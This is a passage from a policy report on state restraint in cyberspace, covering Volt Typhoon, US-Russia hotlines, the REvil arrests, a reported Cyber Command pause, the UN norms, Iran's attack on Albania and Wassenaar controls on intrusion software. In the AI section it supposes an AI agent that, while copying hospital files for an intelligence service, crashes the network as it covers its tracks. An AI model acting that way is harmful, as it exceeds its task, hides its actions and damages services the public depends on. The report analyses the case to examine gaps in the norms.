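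Early that year the FBI also broke up a network of hijacked routers that the group had used to hide its tracks. The group relied more heavily on another system, which Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, described in October 2026. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reports that the hackers string together hijacked devices, use the chain for about four hours on average, then clean up and discard it, and can build a new one in under two minutes. Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including water, energy, rail and emergency services, and warns that its findings are incomplete. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites sources who say Energy Department facilities were also affected.

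China publicly denies involvement. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had come close to acknowledging it at a private meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans present took their remarks as a warning about Taiwan.

Volt Typhoon did not breach the 2015 ban, but another clause of the agreement might apply. It requires each country to help deal with malicious activity from its own territory, and it is not limited to commercial theft. The United States could in principle have asked China for help under this clause, but Washington believes the hackers work for the government it would have been asking to investigate them.

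Ferren, Segal and Doshi write in *The Cyber Gap* (2026) that American countermeasures have not changed China's behaviour either. They add that AI models can now find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. An intruder who loses one foothold should then find it easier to get another.

### How anyone could check a purpose

Network records show where an intruder went and what data was taken, but not who used it afterwards. FireEye could usually tell commercial theft from political spying by the choice of victim and data, but not when the data concerned navigation technology, because the same files could serve an army or a manufacturer. Even the indictment of the five officers did not identify who received the data. It charged them with taking thousands of files from the American arm of SolarWorld, a German solar company, and implied that Chinese exporters of solar products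 got them, but MIT Technology Review notes that some 400 firms fit that description.

For a while, observers could check compliance with the ban without working out the motive for each intrusion. If there were fewer than five known Chinese intrusions in a month, there were also fewer than five known commercial thefts. The United States needed no inspectors in China because most victims were on American soil, and private companies were already paying people to look for intrusions. Bulk theft also gives those people something to find, because the data has to leave the network.

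This shortcut works only while the total amount of hacking is low. Once Chinese hacking picked up again, officials had to argue about its motive. Rosenstein pointed out that many of the victims were in industries that "Made in China 2025", a Chinese industrial policy, had targeted for development. This suggests a commercial motive, but the policy also covers aerospace and shipbuilding, where a military would want the same secrets. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) calls the result a "grey zone".

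A ban on pre-positioning would have the opposite problem. The purpose is often easier to infer, since a small water utility has few secrets worth stealing. But an intruder who takes nothing and returns through a different chain of routers each time may never be counted. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports that, according to the industrial security company Dragos, many of the break-ins may never come to light. A low count would therefore not show that few break-ins had occurred, and any infrastructure deal from the two countries' 2026 talks on AI would face the same difficulty.

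## The United States and Russia: hotlines, a list of protected sectors and a reported pause

In June 2013, two years before his agreement with Xi, Obama reached a more modest one with Vladimir Putin at a summit in Northern Ireland. It consisted entirely of confidence-building measures and did not ban any kind of hacking. The two presidents wanted to keep their governments from misreading a cyber incident and overreacting.

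### Three lines between Washington and Moscow

The first measure linked the two countries' computer emergency response teams, which help defend networks. The teams would regularly exchange details of malware that seemed to come from each other's territory. Officials could ask about more serious incidents through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow had agreed in 1987 to set up to exchange notices about their nuclear forces. In a crisis, the White House cybersecurity coordinator could call the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council on a secure voice line. The measures were meant to reduce the risk that a "misunderstood cyber incident" would cause a crisis, according to the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*.

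The centres exchange messages by encrypted email. Officers at the American centre, in the State Department, work around the clock. They send messages by satellite or undersea cable to the Russian defence ministry, whose staff pass them to the agency that should answer. The American staff translate replies at once and forward them to the agencies concerned. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) explains that the two centres test the line every two hours so that each side knows someone is at the other end.

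Suppose malware that seems to come from a computer in Ohio shuts down a Russian dam. Russia could ask the United States about it before deciding that the American military was responsible. The United States might discover that a criminal had hijacked the computer and tell Russia, but this would only help if Russia believed it.

The centres' best-known message was easier to believe because it described American forces, which Russia could also watch by other means. On 11 September 2001, after a plane hit the Pentagon and cut its normal link to the Russian military, the United States used the centres to tell Moscow that it had raised its alert level and that this was not directed at Russia (Time describes the framed copy on the American centre's wall). A government asked about hacking, by contrast, may be hiding the operation it is asked to describe, and the side that asked can rarely check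 the reply. The same limit applies to the UN's directory of national contacts and to the channel for AI incidents that Washington announced with China in 2026.

### The election message of 2016

The United States first used the cyber line on 31 October 2016, eight days before its presidential election. Hackers had stolen emails from the Democratic Party and scanned state election systems for weaknesses. On 7 October, American intelligence had publicly blamed the Russian government for the thefts. The message referred to that accusation and to the scanning, according to the US Senate Intelligence Committee. It also said that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies in cyberspace, and that the United States would "hold Russia to those standards", according to NBC Philadelphia.

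American officials disagreed about what this achieved. One told NBC that the message was "muddled" because it drew no clear line and threatened no consequences (recounted in the intelligence blog post *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia*, 2016). Another told *The Washington Post* that the choice of channel "was part of the messaging" (quoted in McClure, *The U.S. Response to Russian Pre-Election Meddling*, 2016). Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, did not see the choice as an escalation. She told the committee that Russia often complained that the Americans did not use official channels, and that using one answered the complaint.

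The committee learned of eight messages, four from each side, but only three had any substance. The Americans followed their warning with technical details of the hacking. Moscow denied any connection and said it had been a victim of some of the same activity. The line worked in that the message arrived and Russia answered. But its designers meant it to clear up misunderstandings, and the United States was already confident that Russia was responsible.

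The hacking may have eased, though probably not because of the hotline. In November James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the activity "seemed to have curtailed" since the public accusation of 7 October, according to CyberScoop. The accusation came more than three weeks before the hotline message. Rice also thought that American warnings had some effect, because Russia could have done more and chose not to, but she was not sure. The hotline message was the last of at least five warnings, including one Obama gave Putin in person, so nobody can isolate its effect. WikiLeaks kept publishing stolen emails until the election.

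### Biden's sixteen sectors

In the next attempt, the United States went further and asked Russia to leave certain targets alone. In May 2021 ransomware stopped the Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the American east coast's fuel. Weeks later another attack closed the American plants of the meat company JBS. American officials blamed two criminal gangs, DarkSide and REvil, whose members they believed were in Russia.

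Joe Biden met Putin in Geneva on 16 June and gave him a list of sixteen sectors, from energy to water, that he said should be "off limits to attack, period" (MeriTalk). Biden also asked Putin how he would feel if ransomware hit the pipelines from Russia's oil fields, and by Biden's account Putin replied that "it would matter" (Verdict, 2021).

Putin did not publicly accept the list. He denied that his government was involved in the pipeline attack, and suggested that most of the world's cyberattacks came from the United States and other countries. The presidents agreed only that experts from both sides would discuss what was off limits and follow up on particular incidents, according to CyberScoop (2021). Biden called the following months a "test" (Widakuswara, 2021, *Biden Strikes Realistic Tone After Meeting With Putin*).

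The list would have made a poor text for an agreement. Biden took it from American policy on critical infrastructure, which defines the sectors so broadly that they include casinos, shopping centres, software companies and government offices. A ban on all malicious activity in those sectors would have outlawed most espionage, and a ban on "attacks" would have left open the disputed question of what counts as one.

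The list also protected only the United States, and a reciprocal version would have been awkward for Washington. McClure recounts that days before the 2016 election, NBC reported that American hackers had got into Russia's telecommunications, its power grid and the Kremlin's command networks, and were ready to act if Russia disrupted the vote. If the report was true, the United States had positioned itself to disrupt Russian infrastructure, as it later accused Volt Typhoon of doing to American infrastructure.

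### The arrest of the REvil members

The experts' talks focused on ransomware. In an undated interview, probably from that summer, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said three formal rounds had been held (Levant News, *Russia and US launch cybersecurity dialogue with three rounds already held*).

On 2 July, just over two weeks after the summit, REvil attacked customers of the software company Kaseya and locked the files of up to 1,500 businesses. Biden phoned Putin a week later. He told reporters that he expected Russia to act against gangs on its soil, even ones that did not work for the state, if the United States gave it enough information to identify them. REvil's websites disappeared on 13 July, and nobody publicly established why. They returned in September, when the FBI's deputy director said he had seen no sign of a Russian crackdown. In October agencies from several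 countries, including the United States, hacked the gang's servers and forced it offline again.

On 14 January 2022 Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, announced that it had raided 25 addresses, detained 14 suspected members of REvil, and seized cash, cryptocurrency and 20 luxury cars. It said it had acted at the request of the United States. An American official told reporters that one of the detained men was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. Hackers had defaced dozens of Ukrainian government websites overnight, while Russian troops were gathering near Ukraine's border.

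Six weeks later Russia invaded, and the talks ended. In May 2025 a Russian foreign ministry official blamed the previous American administration for curtailing contacts on information security, according to Sputnik's *Moscow Says No Contacts With US on Information Security* (2025). That December Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of the Security Council, offered to resume joint work against cybercriminals if Washington wanted it (Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025)). The line between the nuclear centres stayed open, although Time reported in 2023 that Russia was about to send less than a tenth as many notices as in 2019.

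The REvil case went on without American help. In October 2024 a Russian court sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years in prison. In June 2025 another four received five-year sentences but were released because of the time they had already spent in detention. The charges mostly concerned stolen payment cards, and none of the eight men stood trial for the attacks on Colonial Pipeline, JBS or Kaseya.

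The raids are good evidence that Russia can arrest ransomware criminals when another country identifies them and Russia's leaders want to cooperate. They do not show that it could stop ransomware altogether. Gangs like REvil rent their malware to partners, some of them abroad, and members the police miss can start again under another name. The timing suggests that Russia used the arrests to bargain over Ukraine, but the FSB may have just finished a case it had begun after Biden's call.

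Biden could also make his request without proving that the Kremlin directed REvil, and the need for such proof makes most complaints about hacking hard to pursue. He only had to give Moscow names and wait to see whether it arrested anyone. An arrest is easy to observe, unlike an order to an intelligence agency to stop hacking. But Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, so once cooperation ended, the United States could not try the men itself.

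Asking a government to act against cybercriminals is also harder when they have ties to the state. In 2026 the Trump administration took a different approach, planning for private companies to help take down cybercriminals overseas. DiMolfetta (2026), in *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program*, points out that criminal hackers and the government are hard to tell apart in Russia. A company that attacks a gang's servers there might be attacking the Russian state.

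### The pause that the Pentagon denied

The third attempt at restraint was American. *Hegseth orders Cyber Command to stand down on Russia planning* (The Record, 28 February 2025) reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, to stop all planning against Russia, including offensive operations. The story relied on three anonymous sources, who said the order would last for the "foreseeable future" and did not apply to the NSA's spying. Donald Trump was then trying to start talks to end the war in Ukraine.

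Other reporters confirmed the order but described it differently. According to the comparison in Zero Day's *Did Trump Admin Order U.S. Cyber Command and CISA to Stand Down*, *The Washington Post* wrote that planning would continue but active operations would stop while negotiations lasted. The Associated Press, in a story carried by the Marshall Independent as *Hegseth orders suspension of Pentagon’s offensive cyberoperations against Russia* (2025), reported that an American official had confirmed a pause in offensive operations and that the CIA's operations were unaffected.

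On 4 March the Pentagon said on its "rapid response" account on X that Hegseth had "neither canceled nor delayed any cyber operations directed against malicious Russian targets". But the day before, according to Stars and Stripes (2025), Hegseth had reposted a message in which a CBS reporter wrote that operations were continuing, although Hegseth had temporarily paused "some provocative offensive actions" in February.

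Don Bacon, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee that oversees military hacking, said at a hearing on 16 May that he had looked into the matter and found "a one-day pause, which is typical for negotiations" (The Record's *Key lawmaker says pause in offensive cyber operations against Russia* (2025)). Eugene Vindman, a Democrat, then called the Pentagon's denial "an outright lie". Laurie Buckhout, the Pentagon's acting head of cyber policy, told the hearing that she could not confirm a pause (transcript in Rev's *Cyber Defense and Warfare Hearing*).

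Bacon's figure of one day is hard to reconcile with the first reports. The Record reported that Hegseth had given the order the week before, so a one-day pause would probably have ended before the story appeared. Yet its sources still described the order as open-ended, and Cyber Command had started to list the missions it had halted. Hegseth may have reversed the order quickly without the sources hearing of it, or Bacon may have counted only the time when live operations stopped. Bacon's account carries some weight because he had access to classified information and had criticised the administration at the same hearing, but he gave no dates.

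A retired deputy commander of Cyber Command told the *Post* that it was fairly common to pause anything that could derail talks. Jason Kikta, another former official of the command, told Zero Day the same about operations, but thought that halting planning would be far outside normal practice. Hackers need to keep up with changes in a target's systems, because a routine software update can lock them out. If planning stops for a few weeks, their options may no longer work.

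There is no sign that Russia held back in return. The attack on Ukrainian railway ticketing came that March. At the May hearing, Buckhout called Russia a continuing and significant cyber threat to the United States. Five days later, agencies from the United States and ten other countries described an ongoing GRU campaign, begun in 2022, against companies that deliver aid to Ukraine. This evidence does not show whether Russian hacking rose or fell during the pause, and if the pause lasted only a day, counting attacks could not show a difference.

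### Why Russia could not have checked the pause

It is not publicly known whether Washington told Moscow about the pause. Even if it did, Russia would have had trouble verifying the pause. Cyber Command hides its operations, so Russian defenders who found nothing would not know whether the Americans had stopped or were hiding well. Defenders who found an intruder could not easily tell whether the pause covered the intrusion, because the NSA, which in early 2025 shared a commander and a campus with Cyber Command, was still free to spy on Russia.

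The denial made this worse. Russia could not have accused the United States of breaking a commitment that the Pentagon said did not exist, and American officials could not have claimed credit for keeping it or asked Russia to match it. Moscow would also have learned little about American intentions from a one-day pause, since hackers lose almost nothing by stopping for a day. A pause of several months would have been more convincing, because the Americans would have risked losing access to Russian networks.

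Handala's pause in April 2026 was easier to check because it covered overt attacks, which victims and newspapers notice. A government could make a similar promise, naming services its hackers will not disrupt before a certain date, and ask the other side to do the same.

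## The UN norms and the measures meant to build confidence

When Joe Biden asked Vladimir Putin in June 2021 to leave certain sectors alone, Russia had already endorsed a similar rule. Less than three weeks earlier, a UN group that included a Russian and an American expert had finished a report reaffirming a 2015 norm against damaging another state's critical infrastructure. That norm is one of eleven, all voluntary. A mediator who wants wording on hacking that governments have already accepted would probably start with them.

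### Six groups of experts

In 1998 Russia brought the subject to the UN, whose documents call it the security of information and communications technologies (ICTs). From 2004 the General Assembly set up six Groups of Governmental Experts, one after another. The Secretary-General picked 15 to 25 states for each group, always including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and each government sent an expert. The experts met in private for a few weeks spread over a year or more. A group could issue a report only if all its experts agreed.

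| Group | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | 15 | No report |
| 2009–2010 | 15 | Short report recommending more dialogue |
| 2012–2013 | 15 | International law applies to states' use of ICTs |
| 2014–2015 | 20 | The eleven norms |
| 2016–2017 | 25 | No report |
| 2019–2021 | 25 | Guidance on what each norm means |

In 2013 a UN group of experts agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do with computers, and that states must not use proxies to commit unlawful acts. The next group, which included a Russian expert, added the norms. On 23 December 2015, the same day intruders cut off power in western Ukraine, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by that group's report.

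The fifth group ended in June 2017 without agreeing on how international law applies to cyberspace. Western experts wanted the report to mention self-defence, the laws of war and countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. Cuba's expert, Miguel Rodríguez, objected publicly that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and legitimise unilateral punishment. Russia and China reportedly had similar objections. Michele Markoff, the American expert, said that some participants seemed to believe their governments could do whatever they liked in cyberspace.

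Cuba's objection to countermeasures has merit, because they mostly help states that can identify an attacker and hit back. Its objection to the laws of war is weaker, because those laws restrict what an army may do and do not authorise it to start fighting. The sixth group of experts addressed this objection by writing that the laws of war apply only in armed conflict, and that recalling their principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". States repeated that passage in the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025).

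In 2018 the UN General Assembly approved two forums. The United States proposed one, a sixth expert group, and Russia proposed the other, an open-ended working group that any member state could join. Both reached consensus in 2021, and a second working group replaced them.

### The norms that bear on a ceasefire

One norm covers how states assign blame. A state that suffers an incident should consider all relevant information, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the severity of the consequences. In 2021, the UN experts added that this information can include the results of consultations between the states concerned. They set no standard of proof, and the norm does not oblige a government to publish its evidence. In a truce, the norm would mainly restrain the injured side, since an army that resumed shelling an hour after a power cut would struggle to show that it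 had considered all the relevant information.

States also agreed not to knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts using ICTs. Under the 2021 guidance, a government that learns of such an act is expected to take reasonable steps to end it, but not to monitor every network in the country. The norm seems to fit DC8044, the group that hacked the Russian emergency app in November 2026 and says it is based in Kyiv. Ukraine could not claim ignorance once the group had boasted about the hack. But a strict reading would exclude the group, because international law mostly binds states, and a private hacker's prank may not be an "internationally wrongful act" at all.

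The norm on critical infrastructure is the most useful for a ceasefire, but it has the most awkward wording. Under it, governments should not carry out or "knowingly support" an operation that breaks their obligations under international law and "intentionally damages" critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its service to the public. Each state decides for itself which infrastructure is critical, and many keep their lists secret. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study by the European think tank Interface, gives the example of Germany, whose cybersecurity law treats only some hospitals as critical infrastructure. Someone who followed the norm and the German law to the letter could conclude that disabling a small hospital was acceptable.

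Under another norm, states should respond to "appropriate" requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack. They should also respond to requests to stop malicious activity coming from their own territory. Russia did roughly this when it arrested members of REvil at Washington's request. The duty to help in the model clause above is a stricter version of this norm, with a deadline.

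The last of these norms protects computer emergency response teams. States should not harm another country's authorised teams or use their own teams to attack anyone. In a truce, these teams are best placed to exchange technical details of a suspicious failure. But some of them are part of intelligence services, so an adversary may doubt that their work is only defensive. Russia's national centre for computer incidents belongs to the FSB, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST, the main international association of response teams, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members.

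None of these norms bans spying. Pre-positioning also escapes them unless the hidden access damages something or impairs a service.

### Whether the norms apply during a war

The 2015 text does not say that the norms lapse when fighting starts, but American officials have often called them norms for peacetime. States have also agreed, most recently in the 2025 report, that the norms do not prohibit anything that international law allows. So if an army may lawfully attack a power station because it supplies a military base, hacking the station does not breach the infrastructure norm.

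Governments targeted by cyberattacks want more from the UN framework. At a UN meeting in July 2026, Pakistan called for clear commitments that healthcare, energy and water stay off limits in both peace and conflict, according to the UN transcript. Such commitments would be unnecessary if the existing norms already protected these services. Iran told the same session that it had faced more than 100 cyberattacks a day during the American and Israeli attack of February 2026. It argued that states which promote the UN framework should condemn those operations, so at least one government thinks the framework matters in wartime.

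The laws of war usually continue to apply during a ceasefire. If negotiators copied the infrastructure norm word for word, a party could argue that it may still hack any substation it could lawfully have bombed. Whether it was right would depend on the ceasefire's other terms, so the clause would not settle the question. Negotiators who borrow the norm should therefore leave out the phrase about obligations under international law.

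### Contacts, tests and exercises

The OSCE, whose monitors watched the front line under Minsk II, also has confidence-building measures for hacking. Its members agreed on eleven in December 2013 and five more in March 2016, all voluntary. Most of the sixteen are about governments exchanging information, such as their strategies, their laws and the terms they use. Others provide for a named contact in each country, protected communication channels and expert meetings at least three times a year.

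The most important OSCE measure in a crisis provides for consultations when an incident could cause political or military tension. It would have suited the Ukrainian power cuts, since Russia and Ukraine are both OSCE members, but no public account seems to describe them using it.

The UN list is newer. States agreed four measures in 2023 and four more in 2024:

1. Name contacts for a global directory, and use it.
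2. Hold dialogue and consultations.
3. Share national strategies, laws and good practice.
4. Develop and practise confidence-building measures together.
5. Exchange information on building technical capacity.
6. Run workshops and training.
7. Exchange information on protecting critical infrastructure.
8. Strengthen cooperation with companies.

Of these measures, only the contact directory gives an official a specific person to call. It opened on 9 May 2024, and each participating state can name a diplomatic and a technical contact. More than 115 of the UN's 193 members had joined by July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025).

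UN staff send the contacts a test message, or "ping", every six months. The working group ran a simulation on four days in March 2025 so that diplomats and technicians could practise their roles. The UN has also drafted a template for messages, though states insisted that its use stay voluntary so that it would not delay urgent requests. Iran and the United States could not use the OSCE's network to reach each other, because Iran is not a member of the OSCE, so a directory open to all UN members fills a gap.

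There is little public evidence that anyone has used the directory in a crisis. The clearest statement on the subject came in July 2026, after several delegations accused Russia of hacking. Russia's delegate complained that they had offered no evidence and had not used the directory, although all of them belonged to it. He concluded that either they had no evidence or the incidents had never happened. His remarks are in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a machine-made transcript.

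The conclusion does not follow, because a government that believes Moscow ordered an operation may see no point in asking Moscow about it. When the United States used its cyber hotline to Moscow in 2016, Russia denied everything. Still, sending a message through the directory takes almost no effort and would deprive Russia of this reply. It would also count as the kind of consultation that the 2021 experts recommended before a state assigns blame.

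EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) lists turning the directory into a working crisis tool among the results to hope for in the next few years, which implies that the directory was not yet one in the summer of 2026.

### A permanent forum

The second working group ran from 2021 to 2025 under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador. It adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, with no new norms. Jeffrey Bean wrote in *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* that the consensus was a significant breakthrough, but that states had watered down meaningful language and done too little to put the norms into practice. According to Digital Watch, the United States joined the consensus but dissociated itself from some paragraphs.

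UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026), a review by the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the agreement on a permanent successor perhaps the working group's most significant result. The General Assembly approved the new body, the Global Mechanism, in resolution 80/16. It works in five-year cycles, with a plenary session in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. Two "thematic groups" do the detailed work, one on specific security problems and one on helping countries build their defences. All decisions need consensus. The design includes no procedure for investigating an incident or ruling on who was responsible.

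Delegates first met on 30 and 31 March 2026 and elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair. They did not agree on an agenda or on who would lead the thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* (2026).

The first working session, from 20 to 24 July, went better. States adopted an agenda covering both 2026 and 2027 (United Nations transcript of the opening meeting), but they kept arguing over procedure. López appointed the thematic groups' leaders herself, and China objected that no earlier UN process on hacking had done this without consensus. China also opposed letting the chair choose topics on the grounds that many states favoured them, arguing that this would turn consensus into a kind of vote (United Nations transcript of the second meeting). Germany and South Korea wanted the first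 group to discuss ransomware and the protection of critical infrastructure.

Outside experts had a harder time taking part because any state could block an organisation from the plenary without giving a reason. EU Cyber Direct reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 that applied. Many of these organisations operate or defend the networks under discussion.

The old dispute over a legally binding treaty also resurfaced. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from the Russian information security association NAMIB, reports that Russia emphasized legally binding agreements and a better contact directory. The American delegate replied that a binding agreement was impossible while some members were hacking others, and that the United States would make such countries "pay a heavy price". He wanted the Mechanism to put the eleven norms into practice.

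The session produced no negotiated text on substance and ended with López outlining the next steps orally. She asked delegations not to negotiate every word of her plan for the thematic groups, whose first meetings she had scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026.

### What states have agreed and said about AI

The agreed text on AI is short. In the threats section of the 2025 report, states noted that AI models had "reduced barriers to entry for the undertaking of malicious ICT activities", for example through AI-generated malware and deepfakes. They added that AI could also provide security solutions, and stressed the need to secure AI systems and their training data. The report's recommendations, the eleven norms and the eight confidence-building measures do not mention AI.

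Delegations said much more about AI in July 2026. The Netherlands warned that AI systems could help attackers find and exploit unknown software flaws, and that AI agents were speeding this up. Greece expected the hacking abilities of the most advanced models to become widely available soon. Australia was particularly worried about AI helping malicious actors plan physical strikes and choose targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross feared indiscriminate attacks and uncontrolled escalation as armed forces and other groups build AI into their cyber operations.

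Russia used the subject to criticize technology companies, including AI developers, that present themselves as neutral while working for their countries' armed forces and intelligence agencies. New Zealand wanted the Mechanism to avoid duplicating other UN work on AI and to focus on what the technology means for cybersecurity. That other work includes the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which had held its first session in Geneva two weeks earlier. López co-chairs the Dialogue, so the two discussions may converge.

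These were national statements, which commit nobody. Most of them described a threat, and the session produced no agreed rule on AI-enabled operations.

The existing norms already cover many AI-enabled operations. A state that damages a power grid breaks the infrastructure norm whether its officers or an AI model typed the commands. The words "knowingly" and "intentionally" create difficulties. If an intelligence service tells an AI agent to copy files from a hospital network, and the agent crashes the network while covering its tracks, the service could say that it never intended any damage. The infrastructure norm also covers activity that "otherwise impairs" a service, and it is unclear whether the impairment has to be intentional. EU Cyber Direct argues more generally that greater autonomy strains norms written for human-directed conduct.

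### Iran's attack on Albania

Albania hosts a camp of about 3,000 members of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group that Tehran considers terrorists and has blamed for hacks inside Iran. On 15 July 2022, days before the group was due to hold a conference at the camp, hackers attacked the Albanian government's network. Officials shut down websites and e-Albania, the portal for most public services. A group calling itself Homeland Justice claimed responsibility, denounced the exiles and published stolen documents. Check Point links Homeland Justice to the same unit of Iran's intelligence ministry as Handala.

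American investigators later found that the intruders had broken in about fourteen months earlier through a known flaw in a Microsoft server and had been copying emails. In July they ran one program that encrypted files and another that wiped disks. Microsoft, which helped Albania investigate, estimated that the attack destroyed less than a tenth of the network.

On 7 September Prime Minister Edi Rama said the evidence against Iran was indisputable, broke off diplomatic relations and gave the embassy's staff 24 hours to leave. No state is known to have broken off relations over a cyberattack before. *A Global Policy Perspective on Offensive Cyberspace Operations* (Huskaj, 2025) calls the break a temporary suspension, but Rama announced that Albania was severing relations with immediate effect. Iran denied responsibility. The United States backed Albania the same day and imposed sanctions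 on Iran's intelligence ministry two days later.

Albania's conduct fits the norm on blame fairly well. It waited 54 days before blaming Iran, brought in Microsoft and the FBI, and had evidence of motive as well as technical traces. It is weakest on consultation. Iran had an embassy in Tirana, but there is no public evidence that Albania put its findings to Iranian diplomats before expelling them.

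Wiping government servers and knocking public services offline is close to what the infrastructure norm describes, and Albania was entitled to decide that these systems were critical. Copying emails for fourteen months broke none of the norms. The two sides could also have argued over what each allowed hackers to do from its territory. If the intelligence ministry's own officers did the hacking, Iran is responsible regardless of what it allowed others to do. But if Iran had blamed patriotic volunteers, Albania could have asked it to stop them. Iran could have accused Albania of sheltering hackers among the exiles, and would have had to show that the Albanian government knew about them.

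The norm on assistance worked between allies, since the United States sent investigators to Albania. There is no sign that Albania asked Iran for help, or that the hackers damaged Albania's national emergency response team. The UN directory of points of contact did not exist yet.

Two days after the break in relations, another attack disrupted the police system that records border crossings. American agencies thought it was probably retaliation for the public accusation. In July 2026 Albania told the Global Mechanism that four more incidents that March had hit its parliament, post office, prosecutor general's office and prisons directorate. It blamed a state-sponsored operation but didn't name the state.

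### Norms without penalties

The Albanian case supports the usual criticism of the norms, that breaking them has few consequences. Interface observes that operations which breach the norms, or even international law, often go unpunished, and that the people who run them rarely aim to comply, thinking instead about political consequences and retaliation. Its study proposes seven "red flags" that should provoke a firm response, including physical harm and pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure. Paul Meyer, a former Canadian diplomat, argues in *Global Cyber Security* (2026) that technology and great-power rivalry have moved faster than the effort to agree on norms.

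Defenders of the norms reply that they were never meant to work like criminal law. States agreed in the 2025 report that the norms reflect the international community's expectations and allow it to "assess the activities of States". Defenders argue that a government accusing another can cite a rule the accused has accepted, which makes it easier for allies to join the accusation. The United States did this in September 2022, when it said that Iran's conduct disregarded norms of responsible peacetime behaviour, including the one on critical infrastructure. Iran never had an expert in any of the six groups, but the General Assembly had adopted the 2015 norms without a vote. At the closing meeting in July 2026, Ukraine defended public accusations and sanctions as a "joint protest" against malicious behaviour, according to the United Nations transcript.

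The reply is right about how governments use the norms, but there is little evidence that such protests reduce hacking. In Albania's case the penalties were the expulsions and American sanctions, and the attacks continued. The United States would probably have supported a NATO ally without any norms. Joint blame may be more useful to small states. After a ransomware attack in June 2025 sent Tonga's hospitals back to pen and paper, Tonga joined Australia and New Zealand in blaming an affiliate of a known criminal group. It might have had trouble doing that alone.

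Accused states can also invoke the shared norms. Russia's delegate defended his country by citing a General Assembly resolution under which accusations against states should be substantiated, language that goes back to the 2015 experts. Iran asked the Mechanism to treat "fabricated attribution" as a threat in its own right. Governments can all endorse the same rule and still dispute the facts, and because the Mechanism decides by consensus, an accused state can block any finding against it.

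## Export controls on hacking tools and the problem of verifying limits on code

The UN norms concern how governments use hacking tools, but in 2013 a group of exporting states tried to control who could buy them. The group, called the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and keeps common lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia, Ukraine and every EU country except Cyprus, but not China or Israel. The lists take legal effect only through each member's own laws, which normally require a company to get a licence from its government before selling a listed item abroad. Each government decides which sales to approve.

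Export controls on hacking tools are the closest thing to an arms agreement on hacking, because they limit the transfer of a weapon, though not its possession or use.

### What the 2013 controls covered

*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck 2018) traces the controls to the Arab Spring, when activists learned that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with Western software. Human rights groups sued a French company over equipment they said had helped the Libyan government torture people. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other Wassenaar members to add two technologies to the dual-use list: systems that monitor internet traffic across a network, and "intrusion software".

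Under the list's definition, intrusion software avoids detection by monitoring tools or defeats a computer's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. The members controlled the hardware and software that generate intrusion software, deliver it or give it commands, along with the "technology" for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. The control system that a company sells to a police force was therefore on the list, but the spyware on a victim's phone was not, so a traveller with an infected phone did not need an export licence.

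The control on technology caused the trouble because it covered the knowledge needed to develop intrusion software. That knowledge could include any explanation of how to exploit a flaw in a program, and people who repair software exchange such explanations every day.

### Why security researchers objected

On 20 May 2015 the American government published a draft rule to apply the controls, and it received almost 300 comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups the objections into three: that the entries were too broad, that they would force companies to seek licences for harmless business, and that the control on technology could cripple legitimate research.

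Under the draft, a researcher in Boston who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed an export licence to email the company an explanation of how an attacker could exploit it, which she would have to provide to get the flaw fixed. Critics quoted by SecurityWeek pointed out that companies often receive such reports at anonymous addresses, so she would not know who was reading hers. Explaining the flaw to a foreign colleague in her own office could also have counted as an export. The security companies Symantec and FireEye complained that the definition fitted their own products, because protective software also "hooks" into a system and changes how its code runs. Just Security doubted that governments could turn the 2013 text into rules that covered the spyware FinFisher but not automatic updaters or information about flaws.

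American drafting caused some of this. Hinck reports that the Commerce Department cancelled existing exemptions for commercial software and offered none for research. But the critics also objected to the Wassenaar text, which the United States could not change alone. It withdrew its draft rule, failed to persuade the other members to change the text in December 2016, and succeeded a year later.

The 2017 revision changed the entries to cover products specially designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of products designed to operate or communicate with it. It also exempted technology exchanged to report a flaw or respond to an incident, and software that only installs updates authorised by a system's owner. National authorities may still check whether an exporter qualifies.

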